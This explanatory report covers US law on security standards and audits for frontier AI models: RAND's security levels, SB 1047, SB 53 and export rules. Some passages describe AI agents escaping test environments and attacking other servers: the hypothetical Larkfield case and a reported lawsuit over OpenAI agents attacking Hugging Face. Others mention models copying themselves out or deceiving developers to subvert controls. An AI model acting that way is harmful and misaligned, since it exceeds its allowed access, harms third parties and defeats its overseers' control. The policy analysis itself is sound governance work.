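# Security standards and independent audits for frontier AI models in the United States: what the law requires before and after 2028

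## What a security standard and an audit would require of a developer

A handful of companies in the United States build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A security standard would set how well these companies must protect their models against theft and tampering. In an independent audit, someone from outside the company would check whether it complies with a law or its own published plan. As of early December 2026, no state or federal statute sets a minimum level of security for such models or requires an audit before one is released. The first requirement to undergo any kind of audit takes effect in Illinois on 1 January 2028. Several laws impose requirements that fall short of a standard, and how far short depends on what must be protected, from whom, and who decides what is enough.

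### Frontier models and their weights

The California, New York and Illinois laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to perform that many.

Researchers usually define the frontier by ability instead. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Such definitions change as the field advances, but applying one requires measuring the model and its rivals. A developer can calculate a model's operation count from its chips and schedule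 before training starts, which is presumably why legislators like the number. But a fixed number covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper, and may miss a capable model that was trained unusually efficiently.

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. RAND estimated that the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took up terabytes, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the file gets the result of that spending and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, its internal layout, to use it. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

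Customers normally reach a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can log their requests, refuse dangerous ones, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this to a copy running on someone else's machines. A thief can also duplicate the file, so other copies may remain after police recover one. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, which makes guarding a particular copy pointless, and RAND left such models out of its study.

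### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well a developer protects its weights now uses the scale from a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each of five classes of attacker. The team generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attacker could feasibly carry out the attack it counters, then adjusted the assignments after further rounds with the experts.

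Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is therefore defined by a kind of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the full description of each attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can spend | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
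| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them; approval by several people; two independent layers of defence |
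| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

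The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 assumes honest staff, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, the defender must assume that an attacker already has a password, works in the building or knows of a software flaw that the defender doesn't. Each independent layer of security is there in case another fails.

The hardware limit at SL4 works because the weights file is so large. If a device lets only 10 kilobytes a second out of the room where the weights are stored, copying out one terabyte takes about three years, while a typed answer to a question takes a moment. The limit is harder to apply for a developer that serves millions of customers at once, because their combined answers need far more bandwidth. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them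 ineffective and severely disruptive to normal use.

They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. At the upper end, some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable one. A statute could therefore draw on something close to professional consensus if it required SL2, but not if it required SL4. RAND described the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

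RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," referring to the top level of its scale. SL5 is already defined more loosely than the other levels, since a system only has to be one that could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations in question. RAND did not believe that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected developers to need help from the national security community.

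In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the top state operations, and estimated that building full-scale ones would cost tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers, has since drafted a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make Security Level 5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could put it in place within six months of deciding to. The design keeps the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave sits in a single building, and any large transfer between enclaves travels on encrypted physical media. The standard acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several sites, and it leaves open whether a private company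 can vet its staff well enough without the government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that it cannot, because only a government can supply counterintelligence against state infiltration.

A more modest goal, securing sites that only run finished models, looks closer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for such sites and argues that proven technology would suffice to build one today. The design requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. How soon a developer could reach the highest security therefore depends partly on what it wants to keep doing with the model.

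Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also extend the scale, renaming the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and adding ISL1 to ISL5 for what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. The ISL measures are applied in addition to those for weights. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model, ready to run, while a stolen insight may improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. Insights can also leak in casual conversation. A law that covers only weights would leave them unprotected, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid saying which insights deserve protection and consider it contested whether society gains or loses when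 general improvements spread.

### Intruders from outside, agents from inside

RAND's 2024 security levels concern how to keep people from stealing, copying or imitating a model's weights. A developer now also faces the problem of keeping its own AI systems inside the environment where it intended them to work.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to know whether its newest model can find flaws in software. It gives the task to agents, which are copies of the model that can run commands and pursue a goal over many steps, and runs them on practice computers that it believes have no route to the internet. The agents find a route and break into another company's server. Nobody has stolen Larkfield's weights. The failure was in the test environment, so in principle a company whose weight storage met SL4 could have the same accident.

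Thiergart and colleagues treat models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems as a distinct kind of insider threat. They judge that defences against state spies overlap substantially with defences against such models, and their first draft contains no measures specific to the latter. The overlap is clear for a model that tries to copy itself out, because it has to move the same terabytes as a spy would, past the same limit on outgoing data. The overlap is weaker for Larkfield's accident. An attack on someone else's server may take only a few kilobytes of commands, so a limit designed to hold back terabytes won't stop it, and background checks on employees don't help either. In the draft's own architecture, AI models run their research experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, so the agents do most of their work in the less heavily guarded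 part of the network.

A legal duty to secure model weights, read literally, does not oblige Larkfield to contain its agents. Brundage and colleagues list information security and unintended system behaviour as separate risks that an auditor should examine. They want auditors to look at systems a company uses only internally as well as at its products.

### Four kinds of legal duty

Suppose Larkfield's model is above the 10^26 threshold and the company's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, which makes Larkfield a "large frontier developer" under the California and Illinois laws. In its security plan, Larkfield promises to keep the weights on its own servers, require two employees to approve every copy, and have outside specialists attack the network once a year to look for weaknesses.

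A law can require Larkfield only to publish this plan. Publication has some value, because outsiders can compare the plan with those of other companies and question Larkfield about it. But Larkfield complies with such a law once it posts the plan on its website. If its engineers later stop getting the second approval, it has not broken the publication rule, though it may have broken another law against misleading statements. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published plans for managing severe risks by December 2025, and eleven of the plans covered the security of weights.

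A stricter law obliges Larkfield to keep to the plan it wrote, so that a copy made with a single approval becomes a violation. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Larkfield still chooses the content, however, and could have written that one approval is enough. Nevo gives a real example of a low target in an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, which planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He adds that OpenAI's framework committed the company to no concrete security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A duty of this kind may also lead a company with careful lawyers to promise less, because a precise promise is much easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate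 safeguards".

A minimum security standard removes that choice, because a legislature, an agency or a standards body sets a level that every covered developer has to reach. If the level were SL3, the two-approval rule would count only to the extent that it helped stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee. Larkfield could keep every promise in its plan and still be in breach of the standard.

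A security standard can list the measures a developer must take or name the kind of attacker the developer must be able to stop. Compliance with a list is easy to check, but the list becomes outdated, and RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's specific weaknesses. Naming the attacker lets the developer choose its own defences but makes it hard to establish whether they work. A year without a known theft is weak evidence that they do because, as RAND noted, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

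Finally, a law can make Larkfield prove to an outsider that it has met its obligations. The value of that proof depends on what the obligations are. If Larkfield only has to follow its own plan, the auditor checks the records of every copy for two approvals. If it has to meet SL3, the auditor must judge whether the defences would hold, and may hire people to try to get through them. Larkfield could pass the first audit by following a poor plan, yet fail the second with a much better one. For this reason, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) treats security requirements, the verification of compliance and enforcement as separate parts of any regime. The public has to take the company's word that it meets a standard unless someone verifies it, and an auditor with no standard to apply can only confirm that the company did what it had chosen to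 do.

### Audit, evaluation and licence

People often use "audit" for any outside look at an AI model, and this blurs three procedures with quite different consequences.

A compliance audit examines a company's conduct over a past period. Larkfield's auditor might read access logs, interview staff and conclude that in March an engineer copied the weights with only one approval. That finding is about Larkfield's conduct, so it would stand even if the model were harmless.

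In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers try to find out what the model can do before it is released, for example whether it can help a novice build a weapon or break into a network unaided, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. Even a perfect result does not show whether the weights are safe from theft. Larkfield could commission excellent evaluations and still keep a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected machine.

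A licence to release is a decision by a public authority, without which publishing or selling the model is unlawful. The authority might base that decision on an audit, an evaluation or both, but neither stops a release unless a law gives it that effect. Larkfield's auditor, for example, may report the March violation in November, when the model has been on sale since April. A company's own promise to hold back a dangerous model is not a licence, because the company itself judges whether its conditions for halting deployment have been met. Nine of the twelve published plans contain such conditions.

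For Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing covers more than compliance. Their auditor verifies the company's claims and assesses its practices against outside standards, with access to such things as model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They consider tests of single models insufficient because risk also comes from hardware and from how a company makes decisions. They grade the confidence an audit can give in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The lowest, AAL-1, corresponds to the best current practice. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. For now, even under a strict audit law, an auditor's conclusions would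 therefore rest partly on the company's good faith.

AI systems also change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want periodic audits, reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. A yearly audit on its own is much better for checking things that change slowly, such as whether Larkfield has a working approval procedure, than for checking the state of a particular model on the day it is released.

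The four duties are to publish a security plan, to follow it, to reach a level set by someone else, and to prove compliance to an outsider. For a company like Larkfield, the legal questions are which of these duties a state or federal statute imposes today, which will bind it from 1 January 2028, and whether, on either date, it must meet any of them before it may release a model.

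## 2023 to mid-2025: binding rules are proposed, vetoed or withdrawn

Federal policy on the security of frontier models began with voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to invest in protecting unreleased weights from intruders and insiders. The commitments did not specify a level of protection, and no law required the companies to keep them. California state senator Scott Wiener later objected in a statement that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

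Over the next eighteen months, officials tried to replace promises with law through a presidential order, a California bill and an export rule. By the end of May 2025, none was in force. The export rule came closest to a minimum security standard, but only for model weights that left the country.

### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order's definition, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with expert notes, describes a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the department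 set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied in practice to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to describe the physical and digital protections around their training runs, say who held the model weights and how the weights were guarded, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events or replicate itself.

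These requirements did not set a security standard. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, had protected its weights with one password shared by forty engineers, the order would have required it only to report that arrangement. The interim rule on testing covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run none had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not provide for an outsider to check whether the reports were true.

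Officials could still have used the reports to identify and warn a company that guarded its weights much worse than the rest, and anyone drafting a minimum standard would have known what was already normal practice. But the reports went to the government, so customers and researchers could not have used them to compare companies.

Biden probably stopped at reports partly for legal reasons. A president cannot impose a duty on private companies unless Congress has already granted the power to do so. For section 4.2, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. A demand for information fits such a law more easily than a rule about how a company runs its servers. The order went further on critical infrastructure, where agencies already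 had regulatory authority, and directed officials to take steps towards making guidelines on AI safety and security mandatory. For model developers, it asked NIST only for guidelines and best practices that might become industry standards.

The order also commissioned a study of models whose weights anyone can download. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting such models at the time and recommended that the government build its capacity to oversee them.

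President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, a list of rescissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Because Congress had never enacted the reporting duty, he could end it without legislation.

### What SB 1047 would have required

A statute is harder to undo, and California had come close to having one in late August 2024, when its legislature passed Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. The bill went well beyond what large AI companies had already promised, although Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that codified those promises, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

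The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered versions of these models that were fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

Before starting to train such a model, Larkfield would have had to put in place "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. These had to suit the risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who gain a lasting foothold in a network. RAND's two highest security levels concern attackers of roughly this kind. But the bill named no level, and protection could be reasonable without being strong enough to stop such attackers. If Larkfield's weights leaked,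 a court would have had to decide what had been reasonable. In judging whether Larkfield had taken reasonable care, the court could have compared its safety plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models. An industry with uniformly weak security might therefore have lowered the standard for its own members, although the bill did not make the comparison conclusive.

Larkfield would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down the model's training and every copy under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded or stolen. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would similarly have needed to be able to cut off a customer. Larkfield would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and follow the full protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether Larkfield had complied.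 The bill gave no separate start date for these duties, so under California's usual rule they would have applied from 1 January 2025.

Before release, Larkfield would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. No American statute has imposed such a condition on frontier models. Larkfield would have made the judgement itself, without needing a licence, and sent the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after the release.

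From 1 January 2026, Larkfield would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with all of the duties above. The auditor would have judged whether the protections were reasonable as well as whether staff had followed the protocol. Larkfield would have had to give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the audit report, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full version. A state agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so auditors might have had only "best practices" to follow in the first year.

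The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation, but only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If that computing cost $100 million, a first fine could have reached $10 million. If Larkfield had merely skipped its audit, the Attorney General could still have sued for a court order, but a fine on that scale would have been unlikely.

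The bill also addressed accidents like the one in which Larkfield's agents break out of a test environment. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included the theft or escape of model weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

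Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters, along with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Wiener argued that society usually waits for a technology to do harm and then regrets waiting. This argument is quite persuasive for stolen model weights, because a rule that takes effect after the theft cannot undo it.

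CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the bill and said that it would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as its global hub. The $100 million floor weakens this objection because it kept most small companies outside the bill's direct reach. The objection is stronger for models with published weights. A developer that published a model would have had to take reasonable care that copies and modified versions did not pose unreasonable risks, even though it could not control how others used them. Some developers might have stopped publishing, which would have hurt smaller companies that build on their models. NTIA's finding that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights supports the opponents on this point.

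A more technical objection concerned the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had shown models above it to be especially likely to cause catastrophes. Supporters mostly treated the number as a rough stand-in for the next generation of models, which assumes that capability depends mainly on the computing used in training. OpenAI's o1 models, however, owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning and to "thinking" for longer before answering, which uses computing after training. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan date these models to shortly after the veto, but OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, while the bill was still awaiting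 the governor's decision.

States might also disagree about whether the count should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies whose yearly spending on computing or AI research exceeds some amount. This seems a better target for security rules, since a thief who gets into a company's network may reach several models at once, along with the methods for training the next one.

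### The veto message, set against the text

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its scope. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's text supports his objection. A state agency would have revised the operations threshold every year, but the $100 million floor was fixed in the statute and would have changed only with inflation. A dangerous model that a company trained from scratch for $20 million would therefore have stayed outside the law, however the agency revised the operations threshold.

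Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. The duties did apply regardless of a model's use, but this hardly matters for the security provisions. If Larkfield sold its model only for writing advertisements, a thief who copied the weights could still use them to look for flaws in a power company's software. Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill in his message both for not going far enough and for going too far.

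The objection that regulation must keep pace with the technology is the one the bill's text supports least. The bill provided for yearly updates to the threshold, the audit rules and the state's guidance, and it required each developer to review its own protocol every year.

Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence, and pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that was preparing guidance on national security risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that guidance, and the state's audit rules to be consistent with it. His criticism is stronger if he meant the 10^26 figure, for the reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give. But federal guidance proved hard to rely on, because Trump revoked the order under which NIST was writing its guidelines less than four months after the veto.

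Newsom's veto message does not mention the audits, the shutdown capability or the cybersecurity duty, so it is hard to tell whether he would have signed the same duties with a different trigger. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of the protocol, but it leaves out the duties that a developer could not have written for itself, especially reasonable security and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

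### An export rule with a security standard inside it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule dealt largely with advanced chips and how many of them each country could buy. It also introduced a control on the closed, or unpublished, weights of certain advanced models.

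BIS (2025) required a licence to send such weights to any country. Applications would face a presumption of denial if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partner countries, which included Britain, Germany and Japan. The rule exempted any model trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best open-weight model, so each stronger open-weight model could have exempted more closed models.

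Companies from the United States and the partner countries would not have needed a licence if they had stored the weights in a facility that met certain security conditions and was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If Larkfield had wanted to run its model in its own data centre in Brazil, the site would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the government's ordinary security baselines for the cloud services it uses, and nine further controls from NIST's catalogue. Larkfield would have had to treat the weights as information of the highest sensitivity, install mechanisms to detect tampering and have no windows in the server core. Each year a FedRAMP-accredited assessor would have had to attest that the site complied, and Larkfield would have had to make the attestation available to BIS.

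Unlike SB 1047's standard, this one set a minimum level of security that the government had fixed in advance and an outsider would have checked. It also covered proprietary training techniques. But it applied to few of the places where weights are at risk. A developer that kept its weights on American servers was not exporting them, so it needed no licence however poorly it guarded them, unless it shared them with certain foreign nationals. It could also keep selling access to customers abroad from those servers.

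The standard never took effect. According to BIS's guidance page, *Advanced Compute Resources*, exporters had 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a full year to meet the main security conditions. Shortly before the May deadline, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* recounts that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. BIS said the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with the dozens of countries placed in its second tier. The diplomatic objection was chiefly about chips, and neither objection implies that weights need less protection.

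### What later drafters kept and dropped

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, traces the high computing thresholds in later American bills to the one in Biden's order. The order's revocation showed that any duties meant to outlast a president had to be in a statute. Congress passed no such statute, and the states went ahead on their own.

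State drafters kept the parts of SB 1047 that most resembled what companies were already doing, which were writing and publishing a safety framework and assessing and reducing risks. They dropped the shutdown requirement, which CSIS finds in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed in 2025, placed no obligations on cloud providers. Legislators in both California and New York wrote independent checks into bills and then removed them. Opposition, which CSIS describes as fierce in New York, is a likelier reason than Newsom's veto message on SB 1047, which raised no objection to audits. The expert report he commissioned after the veto, published in June 2025, proposed third-party evaluations.

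California and Illinois later accommodated some of the critics' objections to scope. They kept the 10^26 threshold but reserved their heavier duties for large frontier developers. This spares small companies those duties, as Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, but does not address Newsom's concern that a cheap model could also be dangerous.

The export rule's security requirements gave drafters a usable model for a security standard, because they relied on an existing catalogue of controls and on assessors who were already accredited. But they were tied to a dispute over chip sales and ended with the rest of the rule. Reviving them would require separating them from trade policy and extending them to model weights that never leave the United States.

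## 2025: California and New York require disclosure, Europe a level of protection

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group what California should do instead. Its leaders, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. They recommended letting developers use their expertise while checking their claims, an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener drew on the advice for Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a "very light-touch approach".

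California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, starts on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to disclose how they protect their models and to follow what they disclose, but let the companies choose the level of protection.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places a few basic duties on anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Only large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must describe and maintain security for model weights. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore train a model as powerful as its rivals' without publishing anything about how it secures the weights.

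A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, according to a January 2026 guide for company lawyers on Mondaq. The topics include how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

Security is another of the ten. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference by the evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, quotes the relevant clause, which requires the developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The clause does not specify how capable an outsider the developer must be able to stop, so a company could plan for an amateur or for a foreign intelligence service.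 It also does not cover training techniques.

Lawyers could also dispute the meaning of "unreleased". The more natural reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them, even if customers already use the model through the developer's servers. If the word covered only models not yet on sale, the duty would end at launch, although a stolen copy would be just as useful afterward.

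The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It must also publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified model. For large developers, the report summarises the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. SB 53 itself requires no other step before release, so a developer could report an alarming result and release the model the same day unless its own framework forbade it.

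SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, every three months or on another schedule that the developer specifies in writing. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously committing a crime such as a cyberattack, or escaping control.

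Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken their security if published, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why. The exception is sensible, because a full public account of a company's defences would help attackers. But outsiders may therefore learn least about the security part of the framework.

### How two developers can both comply

Larkfield, the imaginary developer, includes its security plan in its framework, along with its promise to keep the weights on its own servers. Suppose a competitor of similar size, Brindle, writes that staff with a company password can access the weights and that management reviews this arrangement when it chooses. If both companies describe their practices truthfully and cover the other nine topics, both comply with SB 53. On RAND's scale, Brindle would fall short of SL2 because it commissions no outside security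 reviews.

In March an engineer at each company copies the weights to a portable drive to work on them at home. Larkfield has broken the promise in its framework to keep the weights on its servers, so California can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Brindle made no such promise, so it has broken nothing. Larkfield can rewrite its framework to allow portable drives and publish the new version with a justification, which would make the same copying lawful in April.

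Developers also face some pressure to improve security. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Brindle could not call its password system state-of-the-art protection. Customers can also compare the two companies' frameworks, and a bank choosing a supplier might prefer Larkfield. But customer pressure is unreliable, because customers have limited reason to pay for better security. If a thief used Brindle's model to attack a hospital, most of the damage would fall on people who had never bought anything from Brindle.

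The one-million-dollar penalty is also small, at less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, although the total would grow if a court treated each unauthorized copy as a separate violation. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines for expensive models. SB 53 fines only large developers, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would not face a fine under its penalty clause.

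### How the state would find out

The state sends no auditor to either company, and SB 53's incident reports would not reveal the copy on the portable drive. Kodama and Chen list what a developer must report within 15 days of discovery:

- death or injury caused by loss of control over a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- unauthorized access to weights that leads to death or injury
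- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

On this list, the theft of a model's weights is not a reportable incident in itself, so Larkfield would generally not have to report that a criminal gang had stolen its weights if the gang had not yet hurt anyone. The reporting duty in SB 1047 did not depend on anyone having been hurt. Larkfield would also not have to report its other accident, in which its agents break into another company's server, unless the agents had deceived Larkfield to get round its controls or the break-in had led to injury or catastrophe.

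The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are fairly strong. Employees who assess or manage risk can take evidence of a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An older California statute protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, so a colleague of the Larkfield engineer could safely report the portable drive. Kodama and Chen describe both protections as covering employees based in California, which leaves out staff elsewhere.

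Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, and once they show a violation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the framework.

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on its experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the suit may still rely partly on SB 53.

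Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If Bonta's account is right, California still needed subpoenas to learn about such incidents in the first year of its disclosure law.

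### What the drafters took out of SB 53

A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed this clause before the final vote. Earlier drafts would also have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the final text, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

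At a conference in February 2026, Wiener predicted that the audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also thought it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month.

### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

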